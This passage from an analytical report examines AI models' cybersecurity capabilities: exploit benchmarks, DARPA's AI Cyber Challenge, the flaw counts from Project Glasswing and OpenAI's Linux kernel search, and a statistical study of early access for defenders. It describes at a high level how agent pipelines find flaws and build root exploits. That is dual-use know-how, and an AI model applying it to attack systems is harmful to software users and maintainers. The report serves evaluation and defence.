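| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026 | – | 28.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 100% | 42.4% |

Some of the rise on ExploitGym may come from extra time, because OpenAI ran its own models in September without a time limit. The benchmark's creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws can yield a working exploit in the standard setting, so GPT-6 Astra probably solved about two-thirds of the exploitable ones.

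A model could also do well on old flaws because its training data included descriptions of them, or even finished exploits, but this can't explain every success. Cheng and colleagues describe a case in which Mythos Preview wrote a reliable exploit for a flaw whose public exploits worked only sometimes. The exploit used a plan that Lee had once discussed privately with another expert, and that they had dismissed as too complex.

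To address this problem, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took full control in 39.0% of attempts, and that it found and used two previously unknown flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol took full control in 5.5% of attempts, or 11.5% when it had more room to work. The fall from 100% to 39% does not measure how much Astra had memorised, because some of the new flaws may not allow full control, whereas Lee chose flaws that experts knew or strongly suspected would. The large gap between the two models on recent flaws is better evidence of a real gain in skill.

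Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but in assessments led by OpenAI's experts, GPT-6 Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took over a hardened operating system. The results may differ because the testers used different targets or gave the model different amounts of help.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, treating exploitation and discovery separately. The review combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results from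 an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks.

Epoch AI could not say how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, because every suitable benchmark for that skill had become too easy for the models. Companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, reported many more flaws after they received the model. But the programme offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so they may have found more flaws just because they searched more.

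The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws better than the earlier tools. This is a demanding test, though, because even a very good tool will find little in code with few flaws left.

Epoch AI thinks the main practical gain is in sorting real flaws from apparent ones. A model that can write an exploit can use it to prove that a flaw is real, which saves the maintainers time.

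### Why attack scores say little about protection

Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, explicitly tests defence. In it, the model reads reports about attackers' methods and writes rules for detecting those methods in computer logs. Scores on the other benchmarks are better evidence of the harm a model could do than of the protection it could provide.

An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close all of them. Suppose a network has ten exploitable flaws and a model has an independent 30% chance of finding each one in a single search. An attacker who runs the model once has a 97% chance of finding at least one flaw. A defender who runs it once will find three on average and has about a six-in-a-million chance of finding all ten.

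The defender can improve these odds by starting early and searching repeatedly. If each search were independent, the chance of finding all ten flaws after 20 searches would be about 99%. In practice, a model will tend to miss the same flaws each time, so the benefit will be smaller. The defender also has to repair every flaw without breaking the program, which exploit-writing benchmarks do not test.

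In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to search a test copy of the institute's research platform for security problems, and found and fixed several. One was a faulty setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise was a case study with no comparison group, so it cannot show what the same staff would have found without the models.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

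The main test of defence is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help during the contest. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, reports that teams scored points for finding a flaw, proving it existed and patching it correctly, and that speed and accuracy also counted. A team from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities won the $4 million first prize in August 2025.

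The organisers had planted flaws in real programs, so they knew what the systems should find. In the final, the seven teams together found 54 different planted flaws and patched 43. Published percentages vary because the organisers used different totals. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 planted flaws, which gives 77% found and 61% patched. DARPA later reported 86% and 68%, which match the total of 63 challenges in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. By either count, the systems had improved greatly since the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 37% and patched 25%.

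All these figures pool the results of seven systems. A flaw counts as found if any of them found it, so a company using a single system should expect to find fewer. The teams patched four out of five of the flaws they found, and a patch took 45 minutes on average.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. They produced patches for 11 of the Java flaws but for none of the C flaws. This is a small sample, but it suggests that the patching rate for planted flaws may not carry over to every kind of real software.

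DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. However, a "task" could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, an assessment of someone else's report or a bundle of these, and several teams could succeed at the same one. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That overstates what one system would cost, since seven teams were duplicating one another's work, but $152 is too low as the price of a repaired flaw. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems or the time maintainers need to check the patches.

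DARPA immediately released four of the seven systems to the public and planned to release the other three within weeks, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). It also offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software and work with the maintainers. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, Cybersecurity Dive reported. This shows that the systems were useful outside the contest, at least when their builders used them, but it doesn't show how many other defenders have adopted them.

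The contest is also more than a year old. *SoK* (2026), a research review of the AI Cyber Challenge, calls the final the largest evaluation of autonomous vulnerability analysis, but the teams used models that predate Mythos Preview. Newer models would probably find more of the planted flaws, but their exploit-writing scores don't show how much better their patches would be.

### Security analysts with and without an assistant

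Much of cyber defence is reviewing alerts rather than repairing software. Analysts in a security operations centre decide which alerts need action, and they usually have more alerts than they can examine carefully. This work suits a randomised trial well because each decision takes minutes and the researchers can know the right answer.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a controlled trial at Microsoft. Analysts reviewed emails that employees had reported as possible phishing, which tries to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Some analysts worked alone, while others had a Microsoft product that ranked the emails by priority and gave a verdict on each with an explanation. The analysts with the product correctly identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate.

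The first figure depends heavily on the order of the emails. Suppose 10 of 100 reported emails are malicious and an analyst has time to read 20. In random order, those 20 will include two malicious emails on average. If software puts all ten at the top, the analyst will see five times as many without being any better at judging them. This helps when there isn't time to read everything, but a centre that eventually reads every email would only find the malicious ones sooner.

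The control group's accuracy was probably low. If accuracy means the share of correct verdicts, it cannot exceed 100%, so a 77% relative increase is possible only if the control group was right at most 56% of the time. More skilled analysts would have less room to improve.

Bono also looked for automation bias. The analysts with the product spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not simply approve its "malicious" verdicts. The opposite error, in which the software calls a malicious email harmless and the analyst agrees, matters more for a company's safety.

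Another assistant, ContextBuddy, suggests which background information an analyst should look at, without offering a verdict. In a user study, *ContextBuddy* (2025) found that non-experts using the assistant classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and took 24% less time. Experienced analysts could gain less, since they may already know where to look.

Evidence from daily work is harder to interpret. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent about fourteen months in a large university's security operations centre, building an AI companion and watching analysts, most of them students, use it on live alerts. The researchers could see how the companion fitted into the work, but without a control group they could not measure how many wrong decisions it prevented.

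## Developers' counts of software flaws found and fixed

The organisers of DARPA's contest had planted most of the flaws, so they could check the contestants' answers. When a model searches real software, someone has to check whether each flaw it reports exists, how serious it is and whether anyone has fixed it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published counts of how many of their models' findings got through these steps. Anthropic's counts come from Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026 to let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview for defence before attackers had a comparable model.

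### Who took part in Project Glasswing

About 50 organisations joined Project Glasswing at the start. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026), they included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Five of these companies had also signed the White House commitments. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications.

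The project has produced two separate sets of findings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software in the first weeks. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Daily Security Review's summary, "10,000 Flagged, 97 Patched", combines the partners' discoveries with the patches from the open-source search, so its figures can't be used to calculate a meaningful patching rate.

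### The open-source figures in May 2026

Anthropic published much more detail about the open-source search. The model listed candidate flaws and estimated the severity of each. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, then tried to reproduce some of the candidates it had rated high or critical.

| Stage, 22 May 2026 | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws of any severity | 23,019 | – |
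| Candidates the model rated high or critical | 6,202 | 27% of all candidates |
| Of these, checked so far | 1,752 | 28% of those rated high or critical |
| Real flaws | 1,587 | 91% of those checked |
| Real flaws that reviewers also rated high or critical | 1,094 | 62% of those checked |
| High or critical flaws disclosed to maintainers | 530 | see below |
| Disclosed flaws with a patch | 75 | 14% of those disclosed |

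The 530 disclosed flaws include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked because some maintainers had asked for raw findings, so the 530 are not simply a subset of the 1,094 above them. The severity of those 175 is only the model's estimate. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

One of the repaired flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have exploited it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors.

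Anthropic also projected that the search had already turned up nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. It applied the confirmation rate to all the candidates that the model had rated high or critical:

6,202 × (1,094 / 1,752) ≈ 3,873

This estimate assumes that the 4,450 unchecked candidates are as likely to be serious flaws as the checked ones. Anthropic did not report choosing the checked ones at random, and if the reviewers started with the most convincing cases, a smaller share of the rest will be serious flaws. If the unchecked candidates were confirmed at half the rate of the checked ones, for example, the total would be about 2,500.

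Later figures support one part of the projection. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities and judged 94.2% of them to be real, so the quality of the findings did not fall sharply as the review continued. However, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "real" includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

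The severity ratings are less certain. About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck looked at findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3% (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). If maintainers rated the whole list the same way, the projection would fall to roughly 3,150. Maintainers know how people use their software, which affects how much damage a flaw can do, but they may also be reluctant to rate their own mistakes critical.

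### From May to November

Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the search for flaws in open-source software, covering all severities. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, recorded the dashboard's figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) last updated the dashboard on 2 November.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
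| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those five months, Anthropic's count of reported flaws rose by about 3,500 and its count of known patches by about 530. The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled.

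In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most maintainers were still within the 90 days that its disclosure policy allows them, some fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The 90 days have since passed for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 known patches fixed flaws from that group, they would cover only 39% of it, and some of the patches must be for flaws reported later. Unannounced fixes and mistaken or duplicate reports, which need no patch, may each account for part of the shortfall.

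Maintainers seem to have dealt with the serious flaws first. In May, 14% of the reported flaws rated high or critical had a patch, compared with about 2% of the others (22 of 1,066). By November, maintainers had responded to 71% of Anthropic's reports.

Many findings never reached a maintainer. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 reports had gone out by that route. Some of the other 4,147 flaws were already known, and Anthropic acknowledges that it and the firms lack the capacity to report many of the rest. Anthropic sent nearly two-thirds of its reports without an outside check, which saves its reviewers' time but leaves maintainers to find any false alarms.

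### Checking Anthropic's counts from outside

At first, outsiders could check very little. In April, VulnCheck searched the main public catalogue of software flaws, which lists each flaw by its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers. Only one explicitly mentioned Glasswing. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it without releasing details.

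Anthropic cannot publish the details of an unrepaired flaw without helping attackers, so it publishes a ledger with a hash for each finding, a short code that a program computes from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can run the same program and check that the code matches. A match proves that Anthropic did not invent or rewrite the finding after making the ledger entry, but not that the flaw was real or serious. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries.

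Garrity found that the ledger listed 202 findings as fixed, while the dashboard listed 421. The ledger also listed 245 as withdrawn, which led Garrity to question Anthropic's claim that more than nine in ten findings were real. But a withdrawal does not necessarily mean that a finding was false, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone had already reported the flaw or when an edit to the description produces a new code.

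In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of flaws reported, after finding that it had counted many duplicate reports as separate flaws. It disclosed the correction itself.

Both companies have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to its models and a product that scans code for flaws, and VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. Garrity's comparison uses public records, though, so a reader who distrusts VulnCheck can repeat it.

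### What the partners reported

The partners' results look better, though Anthropic published most of them. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and judged the model's false-alarm rate to be lower than human testers'. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Palo Alto Networks issued over five times its usual number of patches in one release.

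These are before-and-after comparisons, and the partners may have searched harder the second time, since they had free usage credits and probably assigned extra staff. The same effort with an older model might have produced a good part of the increase.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, comes closest to providing that comparison. Its engineers found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as they had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier search had already removed some flaws, which should have made the later one harder. The gain is therefore hard to explain without a better model, although Mozilla may also have searched longer or learned from its first attempt. A fairer test would compare the partners with similar organisations that had to wait for access.

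Unlike the open-source projects, Mozilla also fixed every flaw it counted. Companies with paid engineers can repair their own code without waiting for anyone else. Customers of Anthropic's commercial scanning product had the same advantage. In the product's first three weeks, they used Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as the open-source maintainers were known to have patched by November.

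### The work left to maintainers

Several open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic put the average time to patch a high or critical flaw at two weeks, but that average can only include flaws that have a patch, which in May were one in seven of those disclosed. Flaws that take longer to patch will be included later, or never if they aren't patched.

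Repairing a flaw takes more than correcting code. *The next circle of security hell* (Górny, 2026) describes the work from the viewpoint of a packager for Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system. After discarding the junk reports, maintainers still have to decide how much each remaining one matters and whether the suggested fix works without breaking something else. Some reports describe a real fault that is dangerous only if the software is used in a contrived way. By the time maintainers have worked this out, the flaw may already have a CVE number and an absurdly high severity score. Security scanners then warn users until the flaw is fixed, and users complain.

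Several people may also report the same flaw. In The Register's *Dirty Frag, Copy Fail, Fragnesia*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation said that about 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates. A maintainer still has to read a duplicate closely enough to recognise it.

TechSpot (2026) reported that the number of CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities) fixed in each release of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had risen to nearly 2,000, after years at around 500. Tom's Hardware reported in *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* that the maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed". Evans (2026) noted in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers are sending record numbers of private vulnerability reports on GitHub, where many open-source projects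 keep their code.

One remedy is to filter the findings before they reach a maintainer. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. OpenAI works with Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's contest. Software removes duplicates and likely false alarms, then Trail of Bits engineers confirm the strongest candidates by hand. Filtering reduces maintainers' work, but someone else has to do it, and Anthropic's queue of confirmed but unreported flaws shows how slow it can be.

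The other remedy is to send patches along with the reports. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still oversees the kernel, credited AI fixes with most of the progress in a recent version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. One part of the kernel received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that in November he also suggested the worst of the flood of AI-prompted patches might be over. The kernel has many paid developers, so smaller projects may take longer to recover.

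Maintainers also have less time to act. On 22 August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy posted a public fix for a web library and within minutes saw someone probing a live server for that flaw. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) adds that AI agents could find the flaw from a rough idea of what it was. Automated scanners probe web servers all the time, so one server's log is weak evidence that attackers were reacting to the fix. The experiment with the agents is more worrying, because coordinated disclosure depends on attackers learning little until users have had time to update.

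### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased cybersecurity model to search the Linux kernel for flaws that let someone with a limited account on a computer take full control of it, known as gaining root access. An attacker must already have access to the machine, so these flaws alone do not let a stranger break in over the internet.

The most detailed news account is by Antipov (2026), in *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux*, and Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, explains which AI agents did what:

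1. Scout agents chose 5,034 parts of the code to examine, covering 2.8 million lines, or about 7% of the kernel.
2. In 12 hours, analyst agents flagged 2,308 suspected flaws.
3. Triage agents wrote test programs and ran them on simulated computers. In 30 hours they reproduced 1,724 of the flaws, or 74.7%.
4. Exploit agents tried to gain root access with the reproduced flaws, on ordinary Linux with its standard defences, and produced 1,169 working exploits.
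5. After merging the repeats, OpenAI had 948 distinct flaws.
6. The system drafted patches, and human specialists reviewed the flaws and the patches before sending them to the kernel's maintainers.

Some of the 584 suspected flaws that the agents failed to reproduce may be real, because the system sometimes ran out of time or lacked the right conditions.

A working exploit proves that a flaw exists, but not necessarily the one being tested. In an earlier run, 20 of 200 successful attacks had gained root access through a different flaw, so OpenAI tightened the check. Without that change, the system could have attributed the effects of one serious flaw to several harmless bugs.

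The fifth step removed repeats within OpenAI's own results, but it could not show whether anyone else had already reported the same flaws. The system searched the current version of the kernel, so it was not rediscovering flaws that maintainers had already fixed there. But if Robinson's 30% also applies here, maintainers may already have known about a fair number of the 948.

We also cannot estimate the number of flaws in the whole kernel from this run. Scaling up from 7% of the code would give more than 13,000, but the scouts chose the parts where they expected to find the most flaws.

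The run used $1,213,430 worth of computing at OpenAI's prices, or about $1,280 per distinct flaw. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, gives the same figure per flaw. OpenAI calculated that the same exploits would have been worth $18.9 million to $66.3 million at the rates that hacking contests have paid. But contests pay those rates because such exploits are rare, and nobody would pay the same rates for 948 at once. The $1,280 excludes the work of the specialists who reviewed the results and the maintainers who have to deal with them.

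By the end of the ten-day study, maintainers had fixed 61 (6.4%) of the flaws in the main kernel code. Patches were ready for another 43, and 299 were under public discussion. Antipov does not separate OpenAI's patches from fixes maintainers wrote themselves, so maintainers had accepted at most 61 of OpenAI's patches by then. These fixes came quickly by the standards of volunteer projects. In May, maintainers were known to have patched only 97 of all the flaws Anthropic had reported.

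By contrast, headlines by Leong and Fadilpašić (2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*) credited the model with repairing nearly all the flaws. In *A thousand fewer paths to root*, OpenAI accurately claims that its system "generated patches", but the title describes an outcome that was still a long way off. A fix in the main kernel code protects a computer only after its owner installs a version that includes it. The 299 flaws under public discussion are a particular concern because attackers can read those discussions.

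### Flaws repaired and attacks prevented

Repairing a flaw prevents an attack only if someone would otherwise have found and used it. Many flaws stay in software for years without harming anyone. None of these counts separates them from the few that an attacker was about to discover, so finding 948 flaws might prevent many attacks or almost none.

Duplicate reports give a rough idea of how likely others are to find the same flaws. Garrity identified 18 findings that already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck also noted that the company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the OpenSSL security library well before Anthropic reported it. These overlaps reduce the credit any one developer deserves, but they make repairs more valuable, because if defenders with similar tools keep finding the same flaws, attackers probably will too. The overlap may be smaller for the subtlest flaws,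 which only the best models can find.

Anthropic reported one attack that Mythos Preview helped to stop. A criminal had broken into a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to set up a $1.5 million transfer. The bank used the model to detect and block the transfer. The counts don't include this case because it didn't involve a software flaw.

The counts would also understate the value of a discovery that needs no patch. If a model finds a weakness in a proposed digital signature standard that nobody uses yet, the designers can withdraw the proposal without having to warn users or update computers.

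If the same weakness were found after governments and companies had adopted the standard, they would have to replace it in every affected product, which could take years. Yet a dashboard like Anthropic's would count the early discovery as one finding with no patch. The discovery's value would depend on whether the proposal would otherwise have become a standard and whether another reviewer would have found the weakness before that.

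## A natural experiment on early access for defenders

The partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing reported many more flaws once they had Claude Mythos Preview, but their before-and-after counts cannot show how many they would have found without it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the partners with firms that Anthropic's terms excluded from access. The firms with access disclosed two to three times as many flaws as this comparison predicts, depending on the statistical model. It is much less clear whether attackers had fewer flaws to use.

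### Comparing two changes

Difference-in-differences is a method for estimating the effect of an event that reached one group but not another. Researchers compare how much each group changed.

In the study's raw figures, the firms with access disclosed an average of 29 flaws each per month in the six months before the April 2026 launch and 116 in the six months after it, about 3.96 times as many. Over the same period, the total for all the Chinese firms in the study rose from 157 to 193 a month, a factor of 1.23. If disclosures by the firms with access would otherwise have grown at the same rate, access multiplied them by 3.96 / 1.23, or about 3.2.

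Comparing each group with its own past removes lasting differences between the groups, such as Microsoft being much larger than a router maker. Comparing the two changes removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a growing interest in security. The remaining difference is the effect of access, provided that both groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without it. This "parallel trends" assumption can't be tested directly, because nobody can observe what the partners would have done in 2026 without the model.

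Mosk used the 176,384 entries for January 2024 to October 2026 in the public catalogue of flaws with CVE numbers, and added 720 that appear only in China's national database. Each flaw counts towards the firm whose product contains it, whoever found it. The 13 firms with access are Glasswing's twelve named launch partners, which include Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May.

The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese control from its models since September 2025, so none of them could join at the launch or when the project expanded in June. Many Western firms may have joined in June, which makes them a poor comparison after that. The Chinese firms also make similar products, including phones, routers and operating systems. Anthropic's terms exclude Russian firms too, but the nine in the sample disclosed only ten flaws all year, so they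 add almost nothing to the analysis.

### From a coefficient to a ratio

Mosk's main model is:

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

*N* is the number of flaws published in a given month for a firm's products. "Access" is 1 from the month the firm officially received the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect accounts for the firm's usual level of disclosure, and the month effect accounts for changes common to all firms. The equation adds 1 to *N* because many firms disclose nothing in some months, and zero has no logarithm.

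The estimate of β is 0.784. Because the logarithm is natural, raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives the ratio, which is about 2.2. Firms with access therefore disclosed roughly 120% more than the comparison predicts.

Mosk also fitted a Poisson model, a standard choice for counts:

expected *N* = exp(firm effect + month effect + β × access)

The ratio of the expected count with access to the expected count without it is exp(β), because the firm and month effects cancel. Here β is 1.136, so the ratio is about 3.1, close to the 3.2 from the raw totals.

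The two ratios differ mainly because the first model weights all firms equally, while the Poisson model gives more weight to firms with many disclosures. Disclosures roughly doubled at a typical firm but roughly tripled in total, and Microsoft and Google account for about 70% of the raw rise. Anthropic, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation did not increase their disclosures, and JPMorganChase had none in either period. Mosk applies the lower ratio to the average firm and gets about 36 extra disclosures per month, or 470 per month across all 13 firms. The Poisson ratio implies about 1,000 per month, which is probably the better estimate of the total.

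Adding 1 to *N* also makes growth shared by all firms look partly like an effect of access. A 23% rise in disclosures, which is how much the Chinese total grew, increases log(1 + *N*) by about 0.20 for a firm with 29 flaws a month, but by almost nothing for a firm that usually has none, like most of the Chinese firms. This could account for up to a quarter of the 0.784. The Poisson model avoids the problem and gives the larger estimate, so the increase itself is not an artefact of the formula.

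### The extra flaws and who found them

The extra disclosures included many serious flaws. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those whose potential damage is above the median for all catalogued flaws, rose about two and a half times, or by about 23 per firm each month. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker could exploit over the internet without a password roughly doubled. Mosk describes the rise as largest for high-impact flaws, but the differences between the estimates for the various types are small compared with their margins of error.

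AI tools are especially good at finding memory errors, because a crash confirms them automatically. These errors roughly doubled, but so did "complex weaknesses" such as missing permission checks, which nobody can confirm without understanding what the software is supposed to do.

The firms could have been publishing old flaws they already knew about. To check, Mosk measured the time between reserving a CVE number, which firms usually do when they confirm a flaw, and publishing the flaw. The number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days barely changed relative to the Chinese firms, and the median wait fell from 75 days to 22. The shorter wait doesn't prove that the firms worked faster, because they may reserve numbers later for flaws they find themselves, but it does make a backlog an unlikely explanation.

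Early access to Mythos Preview does not explain the whole rise in disclosures. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32. This is the clearest evidence that the model helped, but it accounts for only a third of the raw rise, or two-fifths if we include flaws that the firms probably found themselves without saying so. Reports from outsiders tripled, from 18 to 54. Some of these outsiders worked for other Glasswing partners, but reports from individuals with no stated employer also tripled, and few of them can have had access to the model. Other AI tools or greater public interest must explain at least part of the increase in outside reports.

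### The speed of repairs

More discoveries could have slowed repairs. Mosk checked this using flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that records when it tells a firm about a flaw and when it publishes the details after a fix. Firms with access became no slower than others at repairing these flaws, and the margin of error excludes a slowdown of more than about 13%. Versions of Linux such as Debian and Ubuntu also passed on fixes as quickly as before, in a median of one day.

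These results include only flaws that the firms fixed and published. The first measure leaves out flaws still waiting in a queue, so it could look good even while the queue grew. The partners' early total of more than 10,000 serious flaws is many times either estimate of extra disclosures. Mosk accepts that a shortage of people to fix flaws may be holding back disclosure of the rest.

### Researchers outside the firms

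Many independent researchers earn money through bug bounties, rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws. If a company finds the flaws first, these researchers have fewer left to report. Mosk followed 7,237 external researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024 and used their work that year to measure how much each depended on the Glasswing firms' code.

After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than expected from the comparison with unexposed researchers (coefficient −0.832; exp(−0.832) ≈ 0.43). The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 7% to 80% fewer. The effect was also small in absolute terms, at about one fewer report every two years for researchers who had done more than half their work on this code.

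These researchers reported about 2.4 times as many flaws as predicted in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They also reported more than predicted in Chinese code, though very few people worked on it. They were no more likely to stop reporting altogether. Mosk concludes that they moved to code where they had less competition from the model, so firms without access gained some of the benefit.

This is consistent with the tripling of outside reports, because the 57% comes from comparing researchers with one another, while newcomers sent the Glasswing firms many more reports than before. The fall may also have begun before the launch. Mosk selected people who were productive in 2024, and some would have become less productive later anyway. The monthly estimates drifted down during 2025, and Mosk acknowledges that some of the later fall may continue that drift.

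### A smaller share exploited, but not fewer flaws

Mosk tracked attacks using two catalogues of flaws known to have been exploited, one from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and one from VulnCheck. A flaw counts as exploited if the first public evidence of an attack appeared by the end of a fixed period after the flaw was published, so newer flaws have as much time to qualify as older ones.

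Before the launch, 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws were known to have been exploited within a month. After the launch, this share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The share exploited within three months also fell by about two-thirds relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms. But the three-month result against the Chinese firms and the one-month result against the non-Chinese firms are not statistically significant, and Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

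The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall even when they exploit as many as before. If firms publish 340 flaws a month and attackers exploit 6, the share is 1.8%. If the firms then publish 1,020 and attackers still exploit 6, the share falls by two-thirds, to 0.6%. In general, if disclosures rise by a factor of *r* and the number exploited stays the same, the share falls by 1 − 1/*r*. With the Poisson estimate of *r* = 3.1, it falls by 68%. The rise in disclosures can therefore explain the entire fall measured against the Chinese firms.

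The comparison with the 26 large firms stops at flaws published in May, when the Glasswing firms' disclosures had risen by only 67% to 100%. That rise alone would reduce the share of flaws that were exploited by 40% to 50%, less than the two-thirds fall. The rest of the fall would require fewer exploited flaws. Mosk's model of the counts estimates about a third fewer, but its 95% interval runs from 68% fewer to 38% more. The unadjusted number of exploited flaws was about 6.5 a month across all the Glasswing firms, both before and after the launch.

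Mosk writes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks, but this holds only for flaws exploited within two or three months. For flaws exploited within one month, the interval extends to about 2.6 times as many. The count model also leaves out flaws published from June onwards, when disclosures rose most. It counts flaws rather than victims, so a flaw that attackers used once counts as much as one they used against thousands of companies.

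Zero-days, which are flaws already being exploited when they are published, offer a more direct test. If the model helped defenders find flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. Zero-days did fall as a share of published flaws, by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms, but this was almost inevitable. Firms often learn of a zero-day because somebody notices an attack, whereas flaws found by searching code have usually not been attacked. Adding thousands of these flaws lowers the share even if every zero-day attack still happens.

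The number of zero-days didn't change significantly. With only about four a month, even a halving would be hard to detect in half a year. Most of the exploits attackers used in those months probably also predated the launch, so any benefit should appear later.

The extra flaws scored about as high as earlier ones on a public system that predicts whether attackers will use a flaw. The number with publicly available exploit code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures, though this estimate is only borderline statistically significant. Attackers may not have had time to use all these flaws, in which case they could return to the rest later.

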